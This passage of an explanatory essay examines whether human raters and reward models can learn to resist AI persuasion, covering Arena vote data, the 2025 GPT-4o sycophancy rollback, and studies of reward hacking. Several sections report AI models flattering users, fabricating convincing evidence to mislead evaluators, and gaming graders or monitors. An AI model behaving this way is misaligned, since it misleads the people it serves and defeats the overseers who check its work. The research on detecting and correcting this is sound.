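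A rater's employer can't easily tell her when she is wrong, because developers rely on human judgment mostly where they have no other way to check an answer. Instead, they often compare raters with each other. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI looked for people with a high rate of agreement (76 per cent) when it recruited raters for GPT-3. Such screening may even discourage learning, because the first rater to see through a flattering style will disagree with colleagues who still like it, and may look careless.

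Instructions can make up for some of this. A company that knows about a tactic can tell its raters to give lower ratings to outputs that use it, and they can start right away without having to learn from experience. But instructions don't help with a tactic that nobody at the company has noticed.

Other raters are volunteers who may not stay long enough to learn much. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Between May 2023 and August 2024 it recorded about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 internet addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published after the project was renamed LMArena, reports that about 70 per cent of a later set of votes were the first in their session. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a similar website run by the French government,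 warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Even so, Arena's voters did become more likely to reject both answers they were shown. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that their makers promise not to alter. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share who said both were bad averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

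Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the conversations. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, because votes from the same internet address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they first voted, by 1.25 points a month. They had presumably used other chatbots by then, so new raters may already know some of what departing raters had learned.

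However, voters' choices between two answers hardly changed. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend. This looks like the general distrust described earlier, which has almost no effect on a reward model trained only on comparisons. A developer who also asked whether each answer was acceptable would have received harsher labels in 2024 than in 2023, and pooling the two years' labels would have mixed two standards.

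Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model as the one that voters preferred over the whole period, so the flat trend can't show whether voters got better at choosing accurate answers. The trend is also an average, so if voters turned against one model's flattery and came to like another's, the two changes could cancel out.

The growing harshness may also have little to do with persuasion. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judged old models against the better ones they had used since. A voter can become dissatisfied with last year's chatbot this way without recognizing any of its persuasive tactics.

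### From a rater's choice to a new model

A reward model reflects what raters preferred when developers collected its training data, and scoring more answers doesn't update it. If raters later see through a tactic that used to sway them, the model will keep rewarding it. Before their wariness can change the answers the public sees, raters must start choosing differently, and developers must collect the new choices, train a new reward model on them, and use it to train a new language model.

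Old labels can also outweigh new ones. In the earlier example, when raters' preference for the agreeing answer fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the trained model's agreement with false beliefs fell from 88 to 12 per cent. If the developers instead add one new label for every four old ones, the agreeing answer is still preferred in 56 per cent of the combined labels. Although every rater has learned to resist flattery, the new model agrees with false beliefs 77 per cent of the time.

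The same arithmetic applies when only some raters learn. If the wary raters choose the agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time and the rest still choose it 60 per cent of the time, more than half of the raters must become wary before most labels favour the other answer.

### Catching only the obvious cases

Raters may learn to reject crude flattery while still liking the subtle kind. Shapira and colleagues show why this could leave a model more sycophantic than before. When training is gentle, the result depends on how agreeing answers score on average compared with correcting ones, so a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. When training is strong, it depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

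Suppose a model has ten equally common ways to agree with a false belief. Nine are tactful, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 55 per cent of the time. The tenth is gushing, and raters prefer it to a correction only 10 per cent of the time. On average, agreement scores slightly worse than correction, so gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with stronger training, at β = 5, a model that used to agree half the time agrees 71 per cent of the time. Almost all of that agreement is tactful, because the raters' choices have trained out the gushing flattery they could recognize.

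Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies higher scores on average. When the researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates on those questions and decreased on the others.

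Sycophancy has persisted through several generations of models. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases when asked "Are you sure?", although the question contains no new information.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same people write the questions and rate the answers. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas a separate rater may not hold that belief. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to be careful with ratings from a chatbot's own users.

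### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

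Users who tried the update in a small test before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day.

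The episode is poor evidence that raters learn quickly, even though it lasted less than a week. Their ratings had helped cause the problem. After the public complained, OpenAI's managers fixed it by going back to an older model, without waiting for the ratings to change.

Members of the public could also share with each other what chatbots tell them. Someone whose chatbot calls her business plan brilliant will discount the praise once she hears that it says the same to everybody. Raters who work alone seldom get to compare responses with other people.

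OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release, and would hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even if users in a trial liked it. If the company keeps to these rules, they will outlast the public's irritation. But the flattery in this case was blatant, and a milder version might have pleased the test users just as much without drawing complaints.

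### Paying people to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who had a clear task and a reason to be careful, unlike ChatGPT users, who can give a thumbs-up without much thought. The researchers used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students also earned more for correct judgments, and they could run their own tests on the programs.

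| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before RLHF | Wrong judgments, after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Evaluators' mistakes, from Wen and colleagues.*

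RLHF raised the evaluators' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more accurate. The evaluators did put in effort, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics to support a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

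A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how the models came to do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the training had cut off most of each story. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models for the story task never saw the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was right. The language model therefore had little chance to increase its reward except by being more persuasive.

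Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't decline as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the result, though perhaps not all of it. They didn't rerun the other story experiment or the programming one, or repeat the tests on people.

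Wen's team defend the set-up in a reply included in the version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum, saying that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that human raters don't have time to check long documents either. But a company that found its reward model had never seen the documents would probably fix the problem. The experiment is still good evidence that careful people can accept polished errors, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces many of them.

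The study also does not show whether the evaluators would eventually have caught on, because it compares their judgments of two models rather than tracking whether those judgments changed over time.

### Forgetting which answer won

A rater can't learn from a mistake unless she remembers, or at least recognizes, what she chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether 50 people recruited online would recognize their own choices. They read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the page asking for the explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

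Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered some of it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

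People who missed a swap may still have made their original choice carefully. The page showed only one answer, so they couldn't compare, and some may have suspected a mistake and not bothered to report it. But if raters remember so little a minute later, feedback that arrives the next week is unlikely to teach them much. In the disclosure game, by contrast, players saw the true number right after each guess.

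Developers may not notice when labels become unreliable either. Wu trained reward models on a public set of human preference labels after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing a tenth of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about a sixth halved the gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while its accuracy still looked nearly normal. For a larger model, about a third of the labels had to be reversed to halve the gap.

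Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more damage when Wu chose the pairs whose answers were closest in quality. A flattering answer and an honest one may often be that close, so these are probably the pairs on which a rater's wariness could help most and confusion could do the most harm.

### Learning to recognize AI text

Some people learn a great deal about AI writing by using it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers to distinguish human-written articles from AI-generated ones, without telling them which answers were wrong. Four who seldom or never used language models for writing identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also attributed about 52 per cent of the human ones to AI, which is close to guessing. Five who often used language models for writing identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook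 only about 4 per cent of the human ones for AI.

In signal detection theory, the first group's sensitivity was about 0.1 and the second's about 3.2. By majority vote, the five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles. They looked for words common in AI text, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

Practice probably accounts for much of this, but Russell and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time. They found one outstanding reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These readers may have been unusually attentive to begin with. If practice produced the skill, it took at most about two years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the experiments used models from late 2024.

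Frequent users also get better feedback than raters do. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so each paragraph is a correctly labelled example of AI text. But she isn't told when a paragraph flatters her or contains a subtle error.

The skill doesn't always carry over to a new model. One of the five identified at least 87 per cent of the articles by earlier models, but only 17 per cent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro. This reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. When the researchers instructed o1-Pro to write more like a person, the same reader identified none of its articles, while the other four still identified at least 87 per cent.

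This skill is of little use to a rater, because an AI has usually written both of the answers she compares. Stock phrases may annoy her enough to change her choice, which would train the next model to avoid them, but she can't use them to judge which answer is accurate.

### Correcting the votes

If raters keep rewarding style, the people who collect their votes can adjust for it. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that came close to the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that people hadn't expected the model to be near the top three. It points to the model's frequent use of lists and line breaks, and to a rival, Claude, that refused too many requests.

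About six weeks after the release, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the Arena ranking that corrected for style. The usual ranking infers each model's strength from its wins and losses. The new version also estimated how much length, headings, bold text and lists raised an answer's chance of winning, and adjusted for those effects. Length had a far larger effect than the other three. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

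The Arena's organizers had adapted, but there is no sign that voters did. Two years later, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from the French website and found that voters still favoured formatted answers. When one answer had more bold text than the other by a typical margin (one standard deviation of the difference), its odds of winning were 19 per cent higher after adjusting for other formatting and for which model wrote it, and 11 per cent higher after also adjusting for length and language.

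Voters may have good reasons for this. Bold text can help someone find the point of a long answer, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a full correction for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with other tests didn't show that the corrected ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

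A correction also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone after newer models seemed to become more emotionally expressive. The correction also adjusts the ranking but leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes, as Wen's team did, will still teach it to prefer whatever style the voters liked.

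### When an AI does the grading

In RLHF, reward models trained on human choices already do most of the grading. Developers can also replace those human choices with the choices of an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare answers. The Arena team, now called LMArena, wrote in October 2024 that most language models were optimized with a reward model or an LLM judge. No public data show how far LLM judges had replaced human raters by 2026.

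Shapira and colleagues see some promise in non-human feedback because it could avoid copying human raters' preference for agreement. But *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaved.

Wu tested fifteen language models as judges by calmly telling them that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always disputed this. But when Wu openly pressed them to change their choices, the typical model gave up its choice 91 per cent of the time. Some models also accepted the false claim more often when they couldn't see their earlier reasoning. For one, acceptance rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. A judge in routine training is seldom challenged on its choices, but an answer it grades could still contain flattery or pressure.

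An AI judge will treat the millionth flattering answer much like the first unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions, so the argument that repeated exposure makes an audience wary doesn't apply to it. However, its developers can correct it faster than they could retrain thousands of people. If they discover that it favours flattery, they can add an instruction against this to every later judgment, though they would have to check that the instruction works.

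Someone still has to discover the problem. OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good before its release, and the main warning came from a few expert testers.

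## Whether adaptation can keep pace with an optimizer that adapts

An audience gains little from learning to resist a tactic if the optimizer has already switched to another. How much it gains depends on how quickly people learn, how often the optimizer changes tactics, and whether experience with one tactic helps people resist the next. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

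### Decay and replacement

Suppose a tactic loses its effect at a constant rate k, and every T days the optimizer replaces it with a new one that starts at full strength. While a tactic is in use, its average effect, as a share of its initial effect, is

(1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

If the effect halves every 30 days, k is about 0.023 per day. An optimizer that changes tactics every 90 days keeps about 42 per cent of the initial effect on average, while one that changes every week keeps about 92 per cent. People learn equally fast in both cases, but weekly changes give them little time to build resistance to each tactic.

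The result changes if lessons carry over from one tactic to the next. Someone who has learned to ignore countdown timers may also be a little warier of "only two rooms left". If each new tactic starts at 90 per cent of the strength of the one before, the tenth replacement starts at about 35 per cent of the original strength. The weekly optimizer reaches that point in ten weeks, and the slower one in about two and a half years.

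| | New tactic every week | New tactic every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, if no lessons carry over | 92% | 42% |
| Starting strength of the tactic in use on day 180, if lessons carry over | 7% | 81% |
| Total effect over all future time, if lessons carry over | 65 days | 379 days |

*Invented figures. The last row gives the number of days at full strength that would have the same total effect.*

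When lessons from one tactic carry over to the next, the hasty optimizer does worse in the long run because it goes through its tactics before they have worn out. This may overstate how much haste hurts the optimizer, though, since people who see a tactic for only a week may not learn enough to become warier of the next one.

The supply of tactics also matters. A new tactic unlike any people have seen before may start near full strength. If people forget, the optimizer may not need new tactics. Suppose it rotates through ten tactics, using each for a week, and an unused tactic recovers half of its lost effect every 30 days. If learning to resist one tactic doesn't help people resist the others, each tactic returns at about 96 per cent of full strength, and the average effect settles at about 88 per cent. With only two tactics, the average settles at about 50 per cent.

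Researchers have measured few of these quantities for advertising. Google's learning curves show how fast people adjust to the general quality of search ads, not how fast they tire of a single tactic. Travellers who learned to ignore false scarcity messages on booking sites also ignored them elsewhere, but the tactic was the same. Zoologists have better data from studying a bird that steals food.

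### A thief with seventeen alarm calls

The fork-tailed drongo follows other animals around the Kalahari Desert and gives an alarm call when it sees a predator. Sometimes it gives the call when there is no predator, then takes the food the other animals drop as they run for cover. Stolen food makes up 23 per cent of what drongos eat by weight. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 wild drongos to find out why other animals keep responding to the false alarms.

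Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, 17 on average, and most of these calls imitate other species. The researchers played three calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 pied babblers, birds that drongos often rob. When all three calls were the same, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third than after the earlier ones. When the third call was different, they stayed alarmed as long as before.

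Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call about 74 per cent of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and a new call then succeeded more often than the old one. A marketer who drops an advertisement when clicks fall follows the same rule, and neither marketer nor drongo needs to know why the old message stopped working.

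Babblers could protect themselves by ignoring drongos altogether, but they would then miss the drongos' true alarms, which are useful. With a drongo keeping watch, its neighbours can spend less time looking out for predators and more time feeding. Suppose a babbler loses one meal by fleeing from a false alarm, and ignoring a true one is as bad for it as losing 100 meals. It should then flee as long as more than about one alarm in a hundred is true. Likewise, even people who have learned exactly how often a chatbot misleads them may sensibly keep using it if its other answers are valuable enough.

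Flower and colleagues suggest that victims might eventually stop being fooled, either by getting used to every call a drongo has or by learning to recognize individual drongos and judge them by their whole record. Judging the individual would be the better defence, because a thief with a bad reputation gains nothing from a new call. People can do this with a named company or chatbot, as they did in the experiments where they saw the correct answers. But the researchers add that evolution may then favour thieves that can disguise their identity, and a dishonest advertiser can do that by registering a new company.

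### When honest signals survive

Biologists have long debated whether contests of this kind ever end. In the late 1970s Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to manipulate each other. According to an encyclopedia article by Hurd, they expected signals to become more exaggerated and receivers to evolve more "sales resistance", each in response to the other.

In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins gave the receiver a more active role, which they called mind-reading. They meant predicting what another animal will do from small clues, which doesn't require understanding its thoughts. A dog has to open its mouth before it can bite, so a rival that notices the open mouth can get away in time. Once rivals do this, the dog can drive them off by showing its teeth without biting. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Beecher, 2021) describes the open-mouth threat of many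 mammals as a signal of this sort. The signal can benefit both animals, since neither has to fight.

Krebs and Dawkins concluded that a conflict of interest leads to costly, exaggerated signals, while shared interests lead to cheap ones that they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations in *Cooperation, conflict and the evolution of communication*. The results suggested that signalling evolves only if it benefits both parties.

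Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) dispute the usual method of reaching such conclusions, in which game theorists allow each side only a few possible strategies and assume that the players know everything about their environment. Under more realistic assumptions, they argue, the stable outcome disappears and exploitative strategies do best in a race that may never settle. Their objection applies especially well to optimized messaging, because an optimizer can find strategies that no theorist thought to include.

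Honest signals can survive a conflict of interest if a dishonest sender would lose more than it gained by copying them. According to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, such signals can take few resources to send, as long as cheating is less efficient than honesty. Biologists used to think they had to be wasteful, like a peacock's tail. The refund guarantee on headphones puts dishonest sellers at a disadvantage, but a confident tone offers no such protection, since a chatbot can use it just as easily when it is wrong.

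### What a rational audience would still accept

Economists study persuasion between people with different interests using a model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender who knows the truth decides how much of it to reveal. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, illustrate it with a standard example in which a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted but the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty.

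If the prosecutor always called the defendant guilty, the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. So the prosecutor calls all 30 guilty defendants guilty, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant he calls guilty is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The model assumes that the judge convicts when the odds are even, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge knows exactly how often the prosecutor misleads him, and he reasons correctly. He decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if he had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information. Even a perfectly rational audience can therefore serve the sender's interests, and learning from experience may at best bring people to the judge's position.

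### Regret and swap regret

The judge knows the prosecutor's strategy from the start. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's strategy and must learn from repeated experience how to respond to each signal. The sender can change strategy at any time and may even know how the receiver learns.

The results depend on two measures of how well the receiver has learned. Regret is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned by following the best fixed rule throughout, such as "go to the river whenever the flag is blue". Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more she would have earned by choosing differently on all the occasions when she saw a particular signal and made a particular choice. A learning method is "no-regret" if average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the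 rounds continue, and "no-swap-regret" if average swap regret does.

Lin and Chen prove that a sender can do nearly as well against a no-regret learner as against a fully rational receiver by using one well-chosen strategy throughout. Against a no-swap-regret learner, she can't do noticeably better than that in the long run, even if she changes her strategy as she learns. But some no-regret learners can be exploited, including "mean-based" learners, who nearly always choose whatever would have earned the most in total so far.

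### The flag that changes its meaning

Lin and Chen prove this last result with an example, retold here with an angler and a guide. Each day the fish are either in the lake or in the river, with equal probability. The guide knows where they are and raises a red or a blue flag. The angler sees the flag, then goes to the lake, goes to the river or stays home. The guide wants her to stay home when the fish are in the river but not when they are in the lake.

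| Angler's choice | Angler earns, fish in lake | Angler earns, fish in river | Guide earns, fish in lake | Guide earns, fish in river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| River | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

*Payoffs adapted from Lin and Chen's proof. Their payoff table also charges the guide 2 when the angler goes to the river on a lake day, which would cancel his gain below unless he used a third flag on lake days.*

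The guide can at best break even with a rational angler. She stays home only if the fish are at least as likely to be in the lake as in the river, and then he can expect to lose at least as much as he gains.

Now suppose the angler keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned under each flag, and picks the choice with the highest total for that day's flag. For the first 200 days, the guide raises the red flag when the fish are in the lake and the blue flag when they are in the river. The angler soon goes to the right place every day, and the guide earns nothing. For the next 200 days, the guide reverses the flags.

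| Running total | Red: lake | Red: river | Red: home | Blue: lake | Blue: river | Blue: home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 days | 10 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| After 400 days | −90 | 0 | 0 | −90 | 0 | 0 |

*Totals if each kind of day occurs equally often.*

After the reversal, a red flag means the fish are in the river. The angler goes to the lake for about ten more red days, until her small positive total there is gone. Her record at the river on red days is still terrible, so she stays home for the other 90, and the guide earns 2 on each. On blue days she finds no fish at the river but keeps going, because her total there stays positive almost to the end.

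The guide has earned 180 over 400 days, an average of 0.45 a day. With a smaller reward for lake fishing and a longer game, his average approaches 0.5. He misled her with flags she had good reason to trust, and he gave up nothing to earn that trust.

By the first measure, the angler has learned well. She earned 110 in the first half of the game and lost 110 in the second, and no fixed rule would have earned more than her total of zero. But her swap regret is large, because she would have earned 90 if she had gone to the river on the 90 red days when she stayed home.

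### Which learner people resemble

These results assume that the receiver gets feedback. After each round, she needs at least an unbiased estimate of what her choice earned her. The students who discussed questions with a chatbot and never saw the answers got no such feedback, so the proof that a careful learner can't be exploited doesn't apply to them, or to raters who can't check the answers they compare.

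Some people who get feedback resemble the angler. In one experiment, an adviser's good record made students more likely to accept the adviser's first false answer. But the experiment ended after that answer, while the guide needs the angler to keep trusting the old record for months. Players in the disclosure game learned from feedback to interpret silence almost correctly, but the senders could not reverse what silence meant.

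A real angler would probably notice that the fish were in the river every time she stayed home. Noticing this is enough to reduce swap regret, and it is easy when the pattern is so obvious. A short memory would also help. If she considered only the last ten days with each flag, she would adjust to the reversal so quickly that the guide would gain and lose about equally. But she would make more mistakes when the signals were noisy, because ten days of evidence can easily mislead.

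New signals are a harder problem. The simplest no-swap-regret method learns about each signal separately. The limit that Lin and Chen give for its average swap regret is proportional to

number of choices × √(number of signals / number of rounds)

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this limit if the signals stay the same, but the limit stops shrinking if the sender keeps introducing new signals at a steady rate. The weekly optimizer in the decay model is a similar case, because its audience never has time to learn about one tactic before meeting the next. A learner who noticed what the new signals had in common with old ones could do better, as an audience does when lessons carry over from one tactic to another.

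Lin and Chen also assume that the sender knows more than the receiver and that the receiver has no private knowledge about her own situation. They note that in games where she does, such as auctions, a sender can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret learner. They also assume that the odds stay fixed, with the fish equally likely to be in either place throughout.

Consulting other sources may not stop an optimizer from learning to persuade people. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) consider a shopping platform whose customers also read a review site that the platform can't see. They prove that the platform can still learn a nearly optimal way to persuade customers by watching what they buy, though the review site may well limit how much the platform can achieve. The platform learns slowly, since halving its average shortfall from the optimum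 takes about sixteen times as many rounds, and calculating the final strategy could take impractically long. In this model, customers are rational and the review site never changes, so only the platform learns.

### Retraining the reward model

In AI training, the reward model plays the role of the audience, since the language model is optimized directly against it. Developers can retrain the reward model on new ratings of the language model's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained both models over four rounds to see whether the language model would stop exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

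They needed a true score to compare with the trained reward model's score, so they used a large existing reward model in place of human raters. The reward models they trained were at most about a fortieth of its size. In each round, the large model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a small reward model was trained to predict its choices.

In the first round, the true score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved further from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the model had moved just as far. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the two scores remained after the fourth, whichever method Wolf and colleagues used.

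The best method kept every comparison from earlier rounds and started with a fresh language model each time. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's language model, it often kept the bad behavior it had learned, even with a better reward model. An optimizer may therefore continue to behave badly even after its audience has been corrected.

Unlike a group of people, the large model had preferences that never changed. If it had rated flattery highly, flattery would have counted as quality, and no amount of retraining would have exposed the problem. Keeping all the old comparisons was safe only because they stayed correct, whereas old ratings from people who later grew warier would be out of date.

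Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, made the correction much faster. They trained language models for counselling and short-story writing, using reward models built from human preferences. Every five training steps, another AI model checked a sample of the answers for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one to a list. A third model then lowered the reward of every answer that showed a listed habit.

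Without these penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. The counselling model eventually started about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

| | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

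*Scores on separate tests of quality, from Baldo and colleagues.*

The same AI model checked for bad habits and graded the counselling test, but two other AI graders also preferred the version trained with penalties. Some rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate, so their penalties had to stay.

To test whether the lessons carried over, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to the 30,000 comparisons used to train the counselling reward model, and trained a new one. It was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test questions, at just under 79 per cent. When they trained a language model on it, quality again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits. Training against one set of exploits had left the reward model open to others, much as the babblers' experience with one call left them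 open to the next.

The penalties worked better because they could change as the language model changed. *Cooper* (2025) reports a similar contrast in mathematics. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on test problems fell from 58 per cent to below 52 around step 120 of training, while the reward rose almost to its maximum. When the reward model learned alongside the language model, accuracy did not collapse.

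A faster monitor doesn't help against a habit it doesn't detect. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only patterns visible across several answers. If hidden tactics survive because nobody penalizes them, a fast monitor could speed up their selection by removing visible tactics sooner. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator could adapt to each other until they reach "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", in which the exploitation continues but is harder to see.

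### A few true answers

An evaluator that keeps changing may also learn nothing useful if it gets no feedback on its errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school maths problems by having it grade its own solutions, without ever showing it the true answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and gave it a higher reward the more probability it assigned to "Yes".

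This worked well at first. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90, close to the result of rewarding correct answers directly. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started to repeat its final answer many times, or to state that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct, and as the grader it marked these responses as correct.

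The grader changed throughout training because it was the same model as the student, but nothing corrected its judgment. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of a panel of four different models, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. The student found empty arguments that most of the panel accepted, so adding graders didn't help where they shared a weakness.

Giving the grader some correct answers did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers supplied them for a tenth of the problems. With answers for only 1 per cent, it declined slightly but did not collapse.

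The scoring method may explain why so few were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to "Yes", so a confident rejection lowered it sharply. Suppose a grader without the answer gives a 90 per cent "Yes" to an honest, correct solution and a 99 per cent "Yes" to a wrong solution with an empty argument. The trick then gains about 0.1 on each unchecked problem. If a grader with the answer gives the wrong solution only a 0.1 per cent "Yes", the trick loses about 6.9 on each checked problem. The trick stops raising the average reward once the grader has about 1.4 per cent of the answers. If the reward were the probability itself, that threshold would be about 8 per cent.

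The same idea might work with human raters. A company could mix problems with known answers into their work and tell them afterwards which ones they got wrong. The known answers would correct the training data directly, and the feedback might teach raters which kinds of answer tend to fool them. But if only 1 per cent of the problems had known answers, that may be too few for a person to learn much from.

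School maths is also an easy case, because the checked problems were like the unchecked ones. A chatbot's developers can check its arithmetic much more easily than its opinion of a user's business plan. A model trained on both might learn to be accurate about arithmetic and flattering about business plans, since the two are easy to distinguish. To prevent that, developers would need some true answers to the harder questions. They could wait to see which forecasts come true, or pay an expert to spend a day on a question that a rater would judge in three minutes. Such answers are slow and expensive to get, and no one has yet shown that a small share of them would be enough.
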